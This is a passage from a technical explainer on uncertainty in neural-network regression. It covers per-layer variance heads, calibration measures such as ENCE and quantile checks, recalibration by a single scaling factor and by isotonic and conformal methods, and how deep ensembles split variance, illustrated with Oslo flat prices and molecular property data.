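The heads are simple because a flexible variance model could match each held-out error separately, as in the third row of the phase diagram table. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on one of the molecular energies in QM9 by replacing the linear head on the combined layers with a small neural network. The network's test NLL ranged from 6.32 to −1.72 depending on the regularisation strength. The averaged linear heads stayed between −3.47 and −3.39 as that strength varied by a factor of 1,000, although even stronger regularisation harmed them too.

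### Features that the mean ignores

Earlier methods of this kind usually read the variance from the last hidden layer, which may lack some of what the variance needs, as in the test with rotated digits. Jordahn and colleagues give a simpler example:

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise. The mean depends only on x₁ and the standard deviation, b·x₂², only on x₂, so the last layer of a network trained on squared error may retain information only about x₁. If so, two inputs with the same x₁ but different x₂ have the same last-layer features, and a variance head on that layer must predict the same variance for both. For flats, this could happen if the average price depended on size and the spread of prices depended on the age of the building. Earlier layers are closer to the raw inputs, so they are more likely to retain information about age.

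A linear head can also fail even when the last layer contains x₂. The noise is large at x₂ = −2, zero at x₂ = 0 and large again at x₂ = 2. The output of a linear head can only rise or only fall as x₂ increases, so it can't be large at both ends and small in the middle. It needs a layer that contains something like x₂².

To find out which failure is more common, Jordahn and colleagues fitted small neural networks to the last layer, since these can use information that a linear head can't. With well-chosen regularisation, the small networks closed the gap to the best linear head on an earlier layer for 10 of 13 targets, and part of it for one more. So in most cases the last layer had kept the information, but in a form that a linear head couldn't use. For the other two targets, one molecular property and the age of people in photographs, the information seems to have been lost.

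The choice of layer can matter a great deal. When predicting the gap between two electronic energy levels in a molecule, a head on the last layer had an average test NLL of 38.2 because it generalised very badly, while heads on the earlier layers scored about −1.4. Averaging all the heads gave −1.48, better than any single head.

### Results on molecules, faces and tables

The main test used QM9, with 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. Jordahn and colleagues compared their heads with four methods that train the mean and variance jointly: the plain log-likelihood loss, the natural parameterisation, the β-weighted loss and the faithful loss. They scaled each jointly trained network's variances by a single factor fitted on the same held-out data. The table gives test NLLs for seven of the 13 targets, and lower is better.

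| Target | Plain loss, as trained | Plain loss, rescaled | Best joint method, rescaled | Held-out heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic energy | 281 | −1.94 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | 31.1 | −2.84 | −2.90 | −3.16 |
| Polarisability | 127 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| Age from photographs | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| Californian house prices | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.519 |
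| Release years of songs | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

In the first column, the plain network's NLL of 281 means that its squared test errors were, on average, more than 500 times the predicted variances. The other three joint methods also did badly on this target, with NLLs of 62 for the β-weighted loss and 164 for the faithful loss. Rescaling the plain network's variances by a single factor lowered its NLL from 281 to −1.94, so most of the error in the variances was in their overall scale.

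Even when the variances shrank, their order often remained informative. Jordahn and colleagues removed test molecules in order of predicted variance, starting with the most uncertain. For most methods and targets, the average error of the remaining molecules fell steadily, as it should if the variances rank the inputs correctly. A user who only wants to know which predictions to check by hand could therefore use even badly collapsed variances.

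The ranking was lost on four closely related energies, including the internal and free energies in the table. There, the jointly trained networks predicted almost the same variance for every molecule, which rescaling can't fix. The held-out heads had their clearest advantage on these four. On the internal energy, they assigned the observed values about 1.6 times the density that the best joint method did.

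The variance heads had the lowest NLL on age and on nine of the ten molecular properties, though sometimes by only 0.01 or 0.02. They did not have the lowest NLL on polarisability because the frozen mean was poor and a variance head can't improve it. The squared-error network had an average error of 0.077 on this property, with large differences between runs, compared with 0.044 for the plain log-likelihood loss.

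Californian house prices are the exception that Jordahn and colleagues discuss, with 0.519 for the heads and 0.434 for the β-weighted loss. A likely reason is that the variances never collapsed there. Training on the two tabular data sets stopped very early, before the network fitted its training points, so the NLL of the plain loss was only slightly worse even without rescaling. The method has much less to correct in such cases. The Oslo flat data, with 26,362 sales, are about as large as the Californian set and may behave the same way.

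### How many held-out points?

Holding out data leaves less for training the mean, but a small held-out set can be enough. On one of the four related energies, the heads still beat every jointly trained network with only about 200 held-out molecules, or 0.2% of the size of the training set. The joint methods' results barely changed with the number of held-out points, as expected, since they use these points to fit only one factor. With this few points, Jordahn and colleagues set aside a fifth of them to decide when to stop fitting, then refitted the heads on all of them.

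This result depended on averaging the heads. Many of the individual heads, and the single head that read all layers together, became unreliable with little data. The test also used an energy on which the joint methods were weak, so 200 points might not be enough to beat them elsewhere.

### Large chemistry models

Jordahn and colleagues then applied the method to UMA and AllScAIP, two large models that predict the energies of molecules. Both had already been trained on 100 million molecules from the OMol25 dataset. The researchers fitted the variance heads on 10,000 further molecules, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated this with three separate samples.

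| Variance | Test NLL, UMA | Test NLL, AllScAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, fitted on held-out data | 0.290 | −0.354 |
| One linear head on all layers | 2.07 | −1.59 |
| Averaged heads, one per layer | −1.36 | −1.94 |

The averaged heads gave the observed energies about five times the density that a constant variance did. Removing the most uncertain molecules first lowered the average error almost as fast as removing those with the largest actual errors. Jordahn and colleagues also fitted two Bayesian methods to the last layer, but their NLLs were no better than about 0.26 on UMA and −0.40 on AllScAIP, close to those of the constant variance. On UMA, the single head on all layers was worse than a constant variance, with a very large spread between samples. On both models, however, its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies better than those of the averaged heads. Earlier layers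 again gave better variances than later ones in UMA, but all layers worked about equally well in AllScAIP, so intermediate layers are not always better.

Running the held-out and test molecules through each model took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, and fitting the heads took about an hour on an ordinary processor. The heads also add very little computation to each prediction, which matters because simulating one nanosecond of molecular motion can take up to a million predictions. Training either model from scratch with a variance output would have taken too much compute, so it is unknown whether a jointly trained version would do better.

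## When is a predicted distribution calibrated, and how is it repaired?

A predicted distribution is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. The log-likelihood loss depends on calibration and on other things, so a model can have a worse loss but better calibration. On the chemistry model UMA, for example, Jordahn and colleagues found that one variance head on all layers had a much worse loss than the averaged heads but was better calibrated. "Calibrated" also has at least three meanings in regression, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

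### Quantiles, variances and single inputs

The most common meaning concerns quantiles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if, for every level p between 0 and 1,

P(Y ≤ the predicted p-quantile for X) = p

The probability is an average over all inputs. For the Oslo flats, calibration requires 10% of sale prices to fall below their predicted 0.1 quantiles, half below their predicted medians, and so on. The interval between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles then contains 90% of prices, which is called its coverage.

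We can check this on held-out data. For each held-out flat, u = F(y) is the probability that the model gave to a price no higher than the real one. A flat that sold for its predicted median has u = 0.5. The model is calibrated in this sense if the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A calibration plot shows the share of u values below p against p, and a calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, summarise the plot with the probabilistic calibration error, which is the average gap between p and that share over a grid of levels.

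Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed a different definition, based on variances. Among all inputs with predicted variance σ², the average squared error should be σ²:

average of (y − μ)², given predicted variance σ² = σ²

Few inputs share the same predicted variance, so we can check this only roughly from data. Levi and colleagues sort the test points by predicted standard deviation into bins with equal numbers of points. In each bin, they compare the root mean squared error with the square root of the average predicted variance. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the average over bins of the gap between these two values, divided by the predicted one. A bin with a predicted value of 0.5 and an actual error of 0.6 has a relative gap of 20%.

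Even a perfect model has an ENCE above zero on finite data, because the errors in each bin are a random sample. With 1,000 test points and Gaussian errors, its ENCE is about 6% with 10 bins and about 11% with 40. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, cites earlier work by Pernot showing that a perfect model's ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, and warns that outliers also distort the measure. ENCE values from papers that use different numbers of bins or test points are therefore not comparable.

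In the strictest sense, a predicted distribution is calibrated only if it is right for every input. For example, the 90% interval for a particular flat must contain its price with a probability of 90%. We can't check this with data, because each combination of inputs usually occurs only once, and one sale shows only whether one price fell inside one interval. The best available substitute is to check groups of similar flats. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) uses "consistency" for calibration among inputs with similar predicted uncertainty and "adaptivity" for calibration among inputs with similar features.

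### Why an average misleads

Suppose half the flats are in new buildings and half in old ones. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for new flats and 3 for old ones, in units of 100,000 kroner. The model predicts the correct mean for each flat, but it predicts a variance of 5 for all of them, which is the average of the true variances 1 and 9.

| Predicted interval | Coverage, new flats | Coverage, old flats | Coverage, all flats |
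|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.98% | 78% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 86% | 93% |

Checking only the overall coverage of the 90% interval, which is 89%, would miss large errors for both old and new flats. A bank that lends against old flats will find prices outside the interval more than twice as often as it expects, and for new flats the interval is more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

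The variance check is even more misleading here. Every flat has a predicted variance of 5 and the average squared error is also 5, so the model is perfectly calibrated by the definition of Levi and colleagues. The 50% interval contains 63% of prices, which does reveal a problem, but widening or narrowing all the intervals equally doesn't solve it. A 90% interval that contains exactly 90% of all prices still covers 99.99% of the new flats and 80% of the old. Splitting the test data by age exposes the error, but this requires data that include age and an analyst who thinks to split by it.

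Levi and colleagues show that the quantile check can fail even more badly. In their example, the target y has a standard Gaussian distribution for every input. The model outputs a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with scale |z|, where z is a fresh standard Gaussian number independent of the input and the target. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian numbers has a standard Cauchy distribution, so y/|z| does too, and u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model therefore passes the quantile check at every level, although its widths are random.

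They also ran a simulation in which the true standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 1, and they replaced the predicted standard deviations with random numbers between 1 and 10. After recalibration by the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, the calibration plot was almost exactly diagonal, even though the predicted standard deviations were unrelated to the true ones. Comparing errors with predicted variances in bins clearly showed this mismatch.

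### Sharpness

A forecast can be calibrated but too general to be useful. If a model predicts the distribution of all Oslo sale prices for every flat, 90% of prices fall inside its 90% interval. But the interval is the same for a studio and a penthouse, so a buyer learns nothing specific to either.

This forecast lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predicted distributions. Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness by the average predicted variance, where lower is sharper. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, so a model can be very sharp and completely wrong. Comparing sharpness is useful only between models that are about equally well calibrated.

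In the example of new and old flats, a model that predicted the true noise level would give 90% intervals of ±1.64 for new flats and ±4.93 for old ones, or ±3.29 on average. A single interval for all flats would have to be ±3.85 to contain 90% of prices. The model with separate intervals is therefore sharper on average, even though its intervals for old flats are wider.

Levi and colleagues add another diagnostic, the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is their spread divided by their average. It is zero if the model predicts the same width everywhere. A high value is desirable only if the widths vary with the actual uncertainty, since the random widths in the simulation also varied a lot.

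### What the loss does about calibration

The log-likelihood loss rewards both calibration and sharpness. If the variances are calibrated in the sense of Levi and colleagues, the squared error averages σ² at each predicted variance σ², so the error term, (y − μ)²/(2σ²), averages ½. Without its constant, the expected loss is then the average of log σ plus ½, so a calibrated model can lower it only by predicting narrower distributions. For the flats, predicting a variance of 5 everywhere gives a loss of 1.30, and predicting the true variances gives 1.05.

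Because the loss is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest when the network predicts the true distribution, which is calibrated in all three senses. But a trained network rarely reaches that minimum. Its variances may have collapsed, or its output distribution may have the wrong shape.

The loss also combines accuracy and calibration into one number, so an accurate mean can make up for bad calibration. For example, a model whose errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 2, and which predicts a standard deviation of 2, is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 1.19. A more accurate model has errors of standard deviation 1 but predicts 0.7. Its loss is lower, at 0.66, but its 90% intervals contain only 75% of the observed values. Choosing the second model is sensible, but its predicted standard deviations need to be corrected before it is used. The correction is easy and lowers its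 loss to 0.50.

### One scaling factor

The simplest repair multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same number s. It takes three steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and run it on m held-out points.
2. Divide each error by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and average them. The factor is the square root of this average: s² = (1/m) · Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²
3. For each new input, predict a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s·σ.

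The formula comes from minimising the held-out loss. When σ is replaced by s·σ, the part of the average loss that depends on s is log s + A/(2s²), where A is the average from step 2. This is lowest at s² = A. For example, if three held-out flats have errors of 0.3, −0.9 and 0.6 million kroner and predicted standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the ratios of error to standard deviation are 1.5, −3 and 1. Their squares average 4.08, so s is about 2, which means the network was overconfident and its standard deviations should be about twice as large.

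Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, applied this repair to four medical tasks, such as estimating a child's age from an image of the hand. Stopping training early would have kept the variances realistic but made the predicted means less accurate. Training until the means are most accurate and then rescaling the variances avoids this trade-off. They also tried replacing the single factor with a small neural network with 16 hidden units, but it tended to overfit the calibration data and was less well calibrated on test images.

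Levi and colleagues compared the single factor with the isotonic method of Kuleshov and colleagues on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around cars and people in photographs. They trained the detector on general photographs, fitted both repairs on about 6,000 road scenes, and tested on about 1,500 others. The table shows the ENCE for the four numbers that define a box.

| Output | Before repair | One factor | Isotonic |
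|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The factors were only between 1.1 and 1.2, but they at least halved the error on three outputs and nearly halved it on the fourth. Fitting a whole curve worked slightly better for the positions and worse for the sizes.

A single factor can't change the shape of the distribution or which inputs have the larger variance. For the new and old flats, the average squared ratio is already 1, so s = 1 and the repair changes nothing.

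### Isotonic recalibration

Kuleshov and colleagues correct each probability level separately, so their repair can also change the shape of the distribution:

1. For every held-out point, compute u = F(y), as in the quantile check.
2. For each level p, compute R(p), the share of held-out points with u ≤ p.
3. Fit an increasing curve through these shares. They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases and assumes nothing else about its form.
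4. For a new input, replace the predicted probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 held-out prices fall below their predicted 0.95 quantiles, R(0.95) is 0.80, and the old 0.95 quantile becomes the new 0.80 quantile. The new 0.95 quantile is the old quantile at the level where R reaches 0.95. If that level is 0.995, the 0.95 quantile of a Gaussian prediction moves from 1.64 to 2.58 standard deviations above the mean.

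Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight small data sets with an approximate Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain. It reduced the calibration error on all eight, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on a data set about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six data sets and slightly raised it on the other two, where the model was already fairly well calibrated. The recalibrated network also had a lower calibration error than a deep ensemble on every data set, but they hadn't recalibrated the ensemble, so this comparison doesn't show which model is better.

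The same curve R applies to every input, so the method can only correct mistakes common to all inputs. The raw shares form a step function, which has no density, but smoothing the curve gives it one. The recalibrated distribution also gives no probability to outcomes more extreme, relative to the prediction, than any in the held-out data.

Levi and colleagues point out that this repair can nearly always produce a good calibration plot, as it did in their experiment with random widths. A good plot after the repair is therefore weak evidence that the predicted widths are related to the actual errors.

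### Conformal prediction

Neither of these repairs, as usually applied, guarantees a given coverage with a finite amount of data. Conformal prediction does, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that it needs no assumptions at all about the model. The basic version, with errors of fixed size, gives intervals of the same width everywhere, as *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) notes. For a mean-variance network, the natural version divides each error by the predicted standard deviation. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, here with 1,000 held-out points and a target of 90%:

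1. Freeze the network and compute a score |y − μ|/σ for each held-out point.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With n = 1,000 this is the 901st smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new input, predict the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

If the predicted Gaussians are exactly right, q is about 1.64. An overconfident network gets a larger q.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out points and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new point's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 901 with a probability of 901/1,001, or 90.01%. In general, the interval contains the target with a probability of at least 90%, and at most 90% + 1/(n + 1) if no scores are tied. With fewer than nine held-out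 points, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so only an infinite interval satisfies the guarantee.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of μ or σ, so a network with random widths gets the same coverage, but its intervals are as useless as before. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) confirms that dividing the errors by an estimated spread preserves the guarantee, and proposes a version for networks that output quantiles. Its score is the distance by which the target falls outside the predicted interval, negative if it falls inside, and the repair moves both ends of every interval outwards by q. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this version when possible, because a predicted standard deviation may not be proportional to the quantiles of a non-Gaussian distribution.

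The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With a held-out set of 1,000 points, the coverage on new data typically lies between 88% and 92%. With 100 points, the coverage's standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a coverage of 85% would not be surprising.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Intervals that always contain the target in group A and never in group B have 90% coverage overall. The new and old flats are a milder case. The network predicts the same σ for both, so the conformal interval is ±3.85 for every flat, which gives 99.99% coverage for new flats and 80% for old ones.

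Conformal prediction can solve this when the groups are known. Running it separately on new and old flats gives intervals of about ±1.64 and ±4.93 and guarantees 90% coverage in each group, but each group needs enough held-out sales. If nobody knows which groups matter, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest binning test points by interval width and looking for the bin with the lowest coverage. That would not reveal the problem here, because the original intervals all have the same width.

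No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every single input without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, if the inputs are continuous, any method that did so would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because the held-out data could always miss a rare kind of flat with extreme prices. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes two lines of recent work. One improves coverage for single inputs in practice but still guarantees only average coverage. The other guarantees weaker versions of per-input coverage.

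The assumption of exchangeable data also fails if the inputs or prices change after calibration, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Fifty-seven tables

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared the repairs on 57 public tabular data sets of 135 to 50,000 rows. They split each data set into 65% for training, 10% for choosing settings, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. Some of their networks output a mixture of three Gaussians and were trained on the log-likelihood loss or the CRPS. The others output 64 quantiles.

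They first tested whether the mixture networks trained on log-likelihood were calibrated without repair. For each data set, they simulated 10,000 calibration errors of a perfect model and compared the network's real error with them. After correcting for the number of tests, they report rejecting calibration on 11 of the 57 data sets. The true count is probably higher, because they also report a p-value of zero for most data sets. A p-value of zero means that the real error exceeded all the simulated ones, so they should have rejected calibration on more than half.

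They then tried two kinds of repair. The post-hoc repairs were quantile recalibration (the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, with different curves for R) and the conformal method for quantile outputs. The other kind, regularisation, adds a penalty for calibration error to the training loss. They chose the penalty strength that gave the best calibration while raising the CRPS by at most 10%.

The post-hoc repairs gave significantly better calibration for all three kinds of network, partly because they used the 15% of the data set aside for calibration and the regularised networks did not. Dheur and Ben Taieb also offer a theoretical reason, proving that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction if the number of points in R(p) is divided by n + 1 instead of n. This change gives each recalibrated quantile the conformal coverage guarantee.

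The ranking changed on overall accuracy for the mixture networks, where the post-hoc repairs had a higher (worse) CRPS than regularisation. Recalibrating them with a curve made of straight segments raised the log-likelihood loss significantly, while a smooth curve improved calibration with little harm to the loss. For the quantile networks, the conformal repair was better than regularisation on both calibration and CRPS. Combining a penalty during training with a repair afterwards didn't improve calibration further and made the CRPS and the log-likelihood loss worse.

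Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore recommend a post-hoc repair when calibration is critical and regularisation when the CRPS or the loss matters too. They average calibration error over all inputs, so the study doesn't show whether any of the repairs improved calibration for a subgroup like the old flats.

### Do the measures agree?

The ranking of repairs depends on the measure used. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) trained deep ensembles of five networks on 16 real data sets and applied four repairs, including isotonic recalibration and variance scaling. For nearly every combination of data set and repair, at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another got worse by more than 3%, so a researcher could make almost any repair look good by choosing the measure afterwards.

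The measures fell into two main groups. The log-likelihood loss and the CRPS mostly agreed with each other, and so did the measures that count how many targets fall below given quantiles or inside given intervals. Some disagreement between the groups is expected, because the log-likelihood loss and the CRPS also depend on accuracy and sharpness, which the counts ignore.

To find out which measures were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and then distorted them. When they made every standard deviation 10% too small, the counting measures almost always detected the error and the scores generally did not, because the change lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 86% but raises the expected log-likelihood loss by only about 0.01. When they distorted the means and the widths together, by different amounts for different points, the counting measures wrongly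 showed an improvement on about half the data sets. The log-likelihood loss, the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) usually detected this distortion.

They recommend the ENCE and the CWC as the most dependable measures, but both can give good scores to poor predictions. The CWC is the average interval width, multiplied by a large penalty if coverage falls short of the target. Intervals of zero width therefore score zero, the best possible value, although they contain almost no observations. The ENCE ignores sharpness and features, so it is zero, apart from sampling noise, for the model that predicts a variance of 5 for new and old flats alike. That model has a log-likelihood loss of 1.30, against 1.05 for the better model, but the loss reveals the failure only when there is a better model to compare it with.

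## What does an ensemble measure that a single network does not?

An ensemble measures how much a prediction depends on chance differences in training, such as the random initial weights. Two networks that start from different weights may predict different prices for the same flat, and the gap can't be computed from either network alone. Recalibrating one network can't supply it, because the correction uses only that network's errors on held-out data.

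### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train every member of a deep ensemble on the whole training set, shuffle the data differently for each, and average the predicted densities with equal weight. Optionally, they also train on copies of the data in which each input is shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss. This smooths the predictions around the training points.

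This recipe doesn't force the members to differ. Older ensembles, such as those of decision trees, often used bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

Neural networks trained on the same data can differ because their loss, as a function of the weights, has many separate low regions, called basins. Gradient descent goes downhill from wherever it starts, so different starting weights usually lead to different basins. Different weights don't always give different predictions, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions as well as the weights. Networks from different random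 starts made different predictions, while copies of one network from different moments of the same training run made similar ones, often despite very different weights.

The order of the data has a smaller effect. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites evidence that, after some early point in training, runs that differ only in the order of their batches end up in the same basin. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) also names the starting weights as the main source of diversity.

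### Combining the predictions

Drawing a value from the averaged density amounts to picking one of the M members at random and then drawing from its Gaussian. The combined mean μ* is therefore the average of the members' means. A draw from member m has an average square of σ_m² + μ_m², so the combined variance is

(1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*²

The average of μ_m² minus μ*² is the average squared distance of the members' means from μ*. The variance therefore splits into two parts:

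(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

The sum on the left is the average of the members' variances, which people usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The sum on the right is the variance of their means, or their disagreement, which people usually read as epistemic uncertainty. Here are both for an ordinary input and a strange one:

| | Ordinary input | Strange input |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 9.9 | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 |
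| Variance from each member | 4 | 4 |
| Combined mean | 10 | 10 |
| Average variance | 4 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 18 |
| Total variance | 4.02 | 22 |
| Total standard deviation | 2.00 | 4.69 |

A squared-error ensemble outputs only means, so its only measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between its members. On the ordinary input, its standard deviation is 0.14 and its 95% interval runs from 9.72 to 10.28. If the target really has a standard deviation of 2, that interval contains about 11% of outcomes, and the average log-likelihood loss is about 98, compared with 1.19 for the deep ensemble. Adding members doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.02 variance between members more precise. Collecting more data tends to make things worse, since the members agree more closely while the noise stays the same. On real data, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates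 from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement made up only about a tenth of a deep ensemble's predicted variance for Californian house prices.

On the strange input, the squared-error ensemble's standard deviation is 4.24, close to the deep ensemble's 4.69. Its spread can therefore be a reasonable warning that an input is unfamiliar, yet still be useless for setting the width of an interval on familiar inputs.

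A single mean-variance network has the opposite weakness, because the disagreement between members is always zero when there is only one. On the strange input, the network we happened to train might predict a mean of 4 or 16, with a standard deviation of 2 either way. These predictions are six standard deviations apart, but neither shows that the other was possible. The variance output can't capture this disagreement because it learned from one network's errors on the training inputs. The variance of 4 that each member predicts at the strange input is itself an extrapolation.

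Five members give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If the members' means scatter like draws from a Gaussian, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 57% of the true value and is 20% too low on average, because it measures distances from the five members' own mean. A disagreement of 18 could easily have been half or twice that with different random starts.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also replace the averaged density with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which makes quantiles easy to compute. This is harmless on the ordinary input. On the strange input, the average of the five Gaussians is much flatter than a bell curve, and the single Gaussian's 50% interval contains only 42% of the average's probability, though its 90% interval contains 92%.

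### What sets the size of the disagreement

A linear model shows why ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one input is 1 for a detached house and 0 for a flat, and every home in the training data is a flat. The gradient for this input's weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The members can agree exactly on the price of a flat, but for a detached house each adds its own random weight to the predicted price.

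Young proves a general version for linear models that fit every training point exactly. The disagreement at a new input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training inputs don't cover, where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Simulations matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%. So the disagreement grows with unfamiliarity, but its size is partly arbitrary, because doubling α quadruples it even when the data stay the same. Adding a penalty on large weights would shrink the unused weight to zero in every member, and the members would then all agree about a kind of home that was missing from the training data.

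The size of the networks also affects what their disagreement measures. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies networks whose hidden units keep their random weights, so that training changes only the last layer. When each network has more hidden units than there are training points, the average of infinitely many such networks is the same function as one infinitely wide network. The disagreement is then the expected squared gap between a member and that infinitely wide network. It measures how much the prediction would change with a bigger network, which may have little to do with how much it would change with more data. The proof covers squared-error ensembles with little or no regularisation. Ordinary trained networks followed the pattern less sharply in the paper's experiments, so the result probably explains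 only part of the disagreement in deep ensembles.

Disagreement between ensemble members can therefore vanish as the members grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests, which are averages of many decision trees. If a single tree's prediction has a variance of 1 across random seeds, a 100-tree forest's prediction has a variance of 0.01. Two such forests agree more closely than two single trees, even though they have seen no more data. A large neural network may behave like an average of many smaller ones, so closer agreement between larger networks isn't evidence that they have learned more.

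### Agreement is not evidence of correctness

All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data. For the three flats with identical entries that sold for 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0 million kroner, every network that fits them properly predicts 4.2 million, whatever its starting weights, so the disagreement is zero. But three other sales of the same kind of flat would have had a different average. The standard error of the mean, estimated from the spread of the three prices, is about 0.42 million, and the ensemble's disagreement includes none of this uncertainty.

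Jiménez and colleagues use "data uncertainty" for the part that the ensemble omits and "procedural uncertainty" for the part that comes from random starts and data order. They measured both on the artificial problem described earlier, where they could draw new data at will. They drew 20 data sets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the variance across all the networks with the disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble of ten. The disagreement within the ensemble was lower than the full variance. Bootstrapped ensembles, which use bagging, also fell short, even though their members see different samples.

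Members can also share a mistake, for example because the regularisation smooths away the same bump in the true curve. A simple identity shows how little averaging helps in that case. For an observed value y,

(μ* − y)² = average of (μ_m − y)² − disagreement

Fredsgaard and Schmidt give a version of this for other losses. Suppose y is 13. On the ordinary input, the members' squared errors average 9.02 and the ensemble's squared error is 9.00. On the strange input, the members' average is 27 and the ensemble's is 9. Averaging the members' predictions removes the part of the error that comes from their disagreement and leaves the part they share. The shared part raises the members' predicted variances, as in any mean-variance network, so it is counted as noise.

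Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. This is sensible for most deep ensembles, but the estimate isn't always a lower bound. By Young's formula, large starting weights can push the disagreement between networks above the real uncertainty.

The estimate can also be far too low. Young considers networks trained on a huge number of simulated problems, as the TabPFN models are. If training succeeds, every member learns the same best prediction. In the earlier example of a hidden bit that the training data give no information about, that prediction is 50% for each value. The members agree perfectly, so the ensemble wrongly counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. In Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same.

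### When the combined variance is too large

The combined variance can also overstate the error of the ensemble's prediction. Each member's variance describes the errors of that member's mean, but the ensemble predicts the average of the means, which is more accurate. Suppose the members' squared errors average 4, their variances are correctly 4, and the disagreement is 1. By the identity above, the ensemble's mean squared error is 3, but the combined variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the predicted standard deviation is 29% too large. In general, if the members' variances match their own squared errors, the combined variance is too large by twice the disagreement. On the ordinary input the excess is 0.04, which is negligible.

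Yang and Li (2023), in *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction*, ran into this problem when predicting properties of molecules. They freeze every weight except those of the variance outputs, then retrain these on the log-likelihood loss, using the ensemble's mean and the members' average variance in place of each member's own outputs. The means don't change, so the disagreement doesn't either. In the example, the average variance would fall from 4 to 3. Adding the disagreement would still give 4, which is 1 too high, so the total needs to be checked separately.

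Large networks, however, often predict variances that are too small, and the disagreement between members makes up some of the shortfall. It is hard to know in advance whether the combined variance will be too large or too small, so the practical approach is to combine the members first and then fit a scaling factor to the combined distribution on held-out data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite evidence from classification that calibrating each member separately can leave the ensemble underconfident.

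### Which part is epistemic?

The total variance is the same whatever we call its two parts, so a bank that only needs a price range can ignore the names. The names matter if the bank wants to know whether buying more data would help, but researchers disagree about what the names mean.

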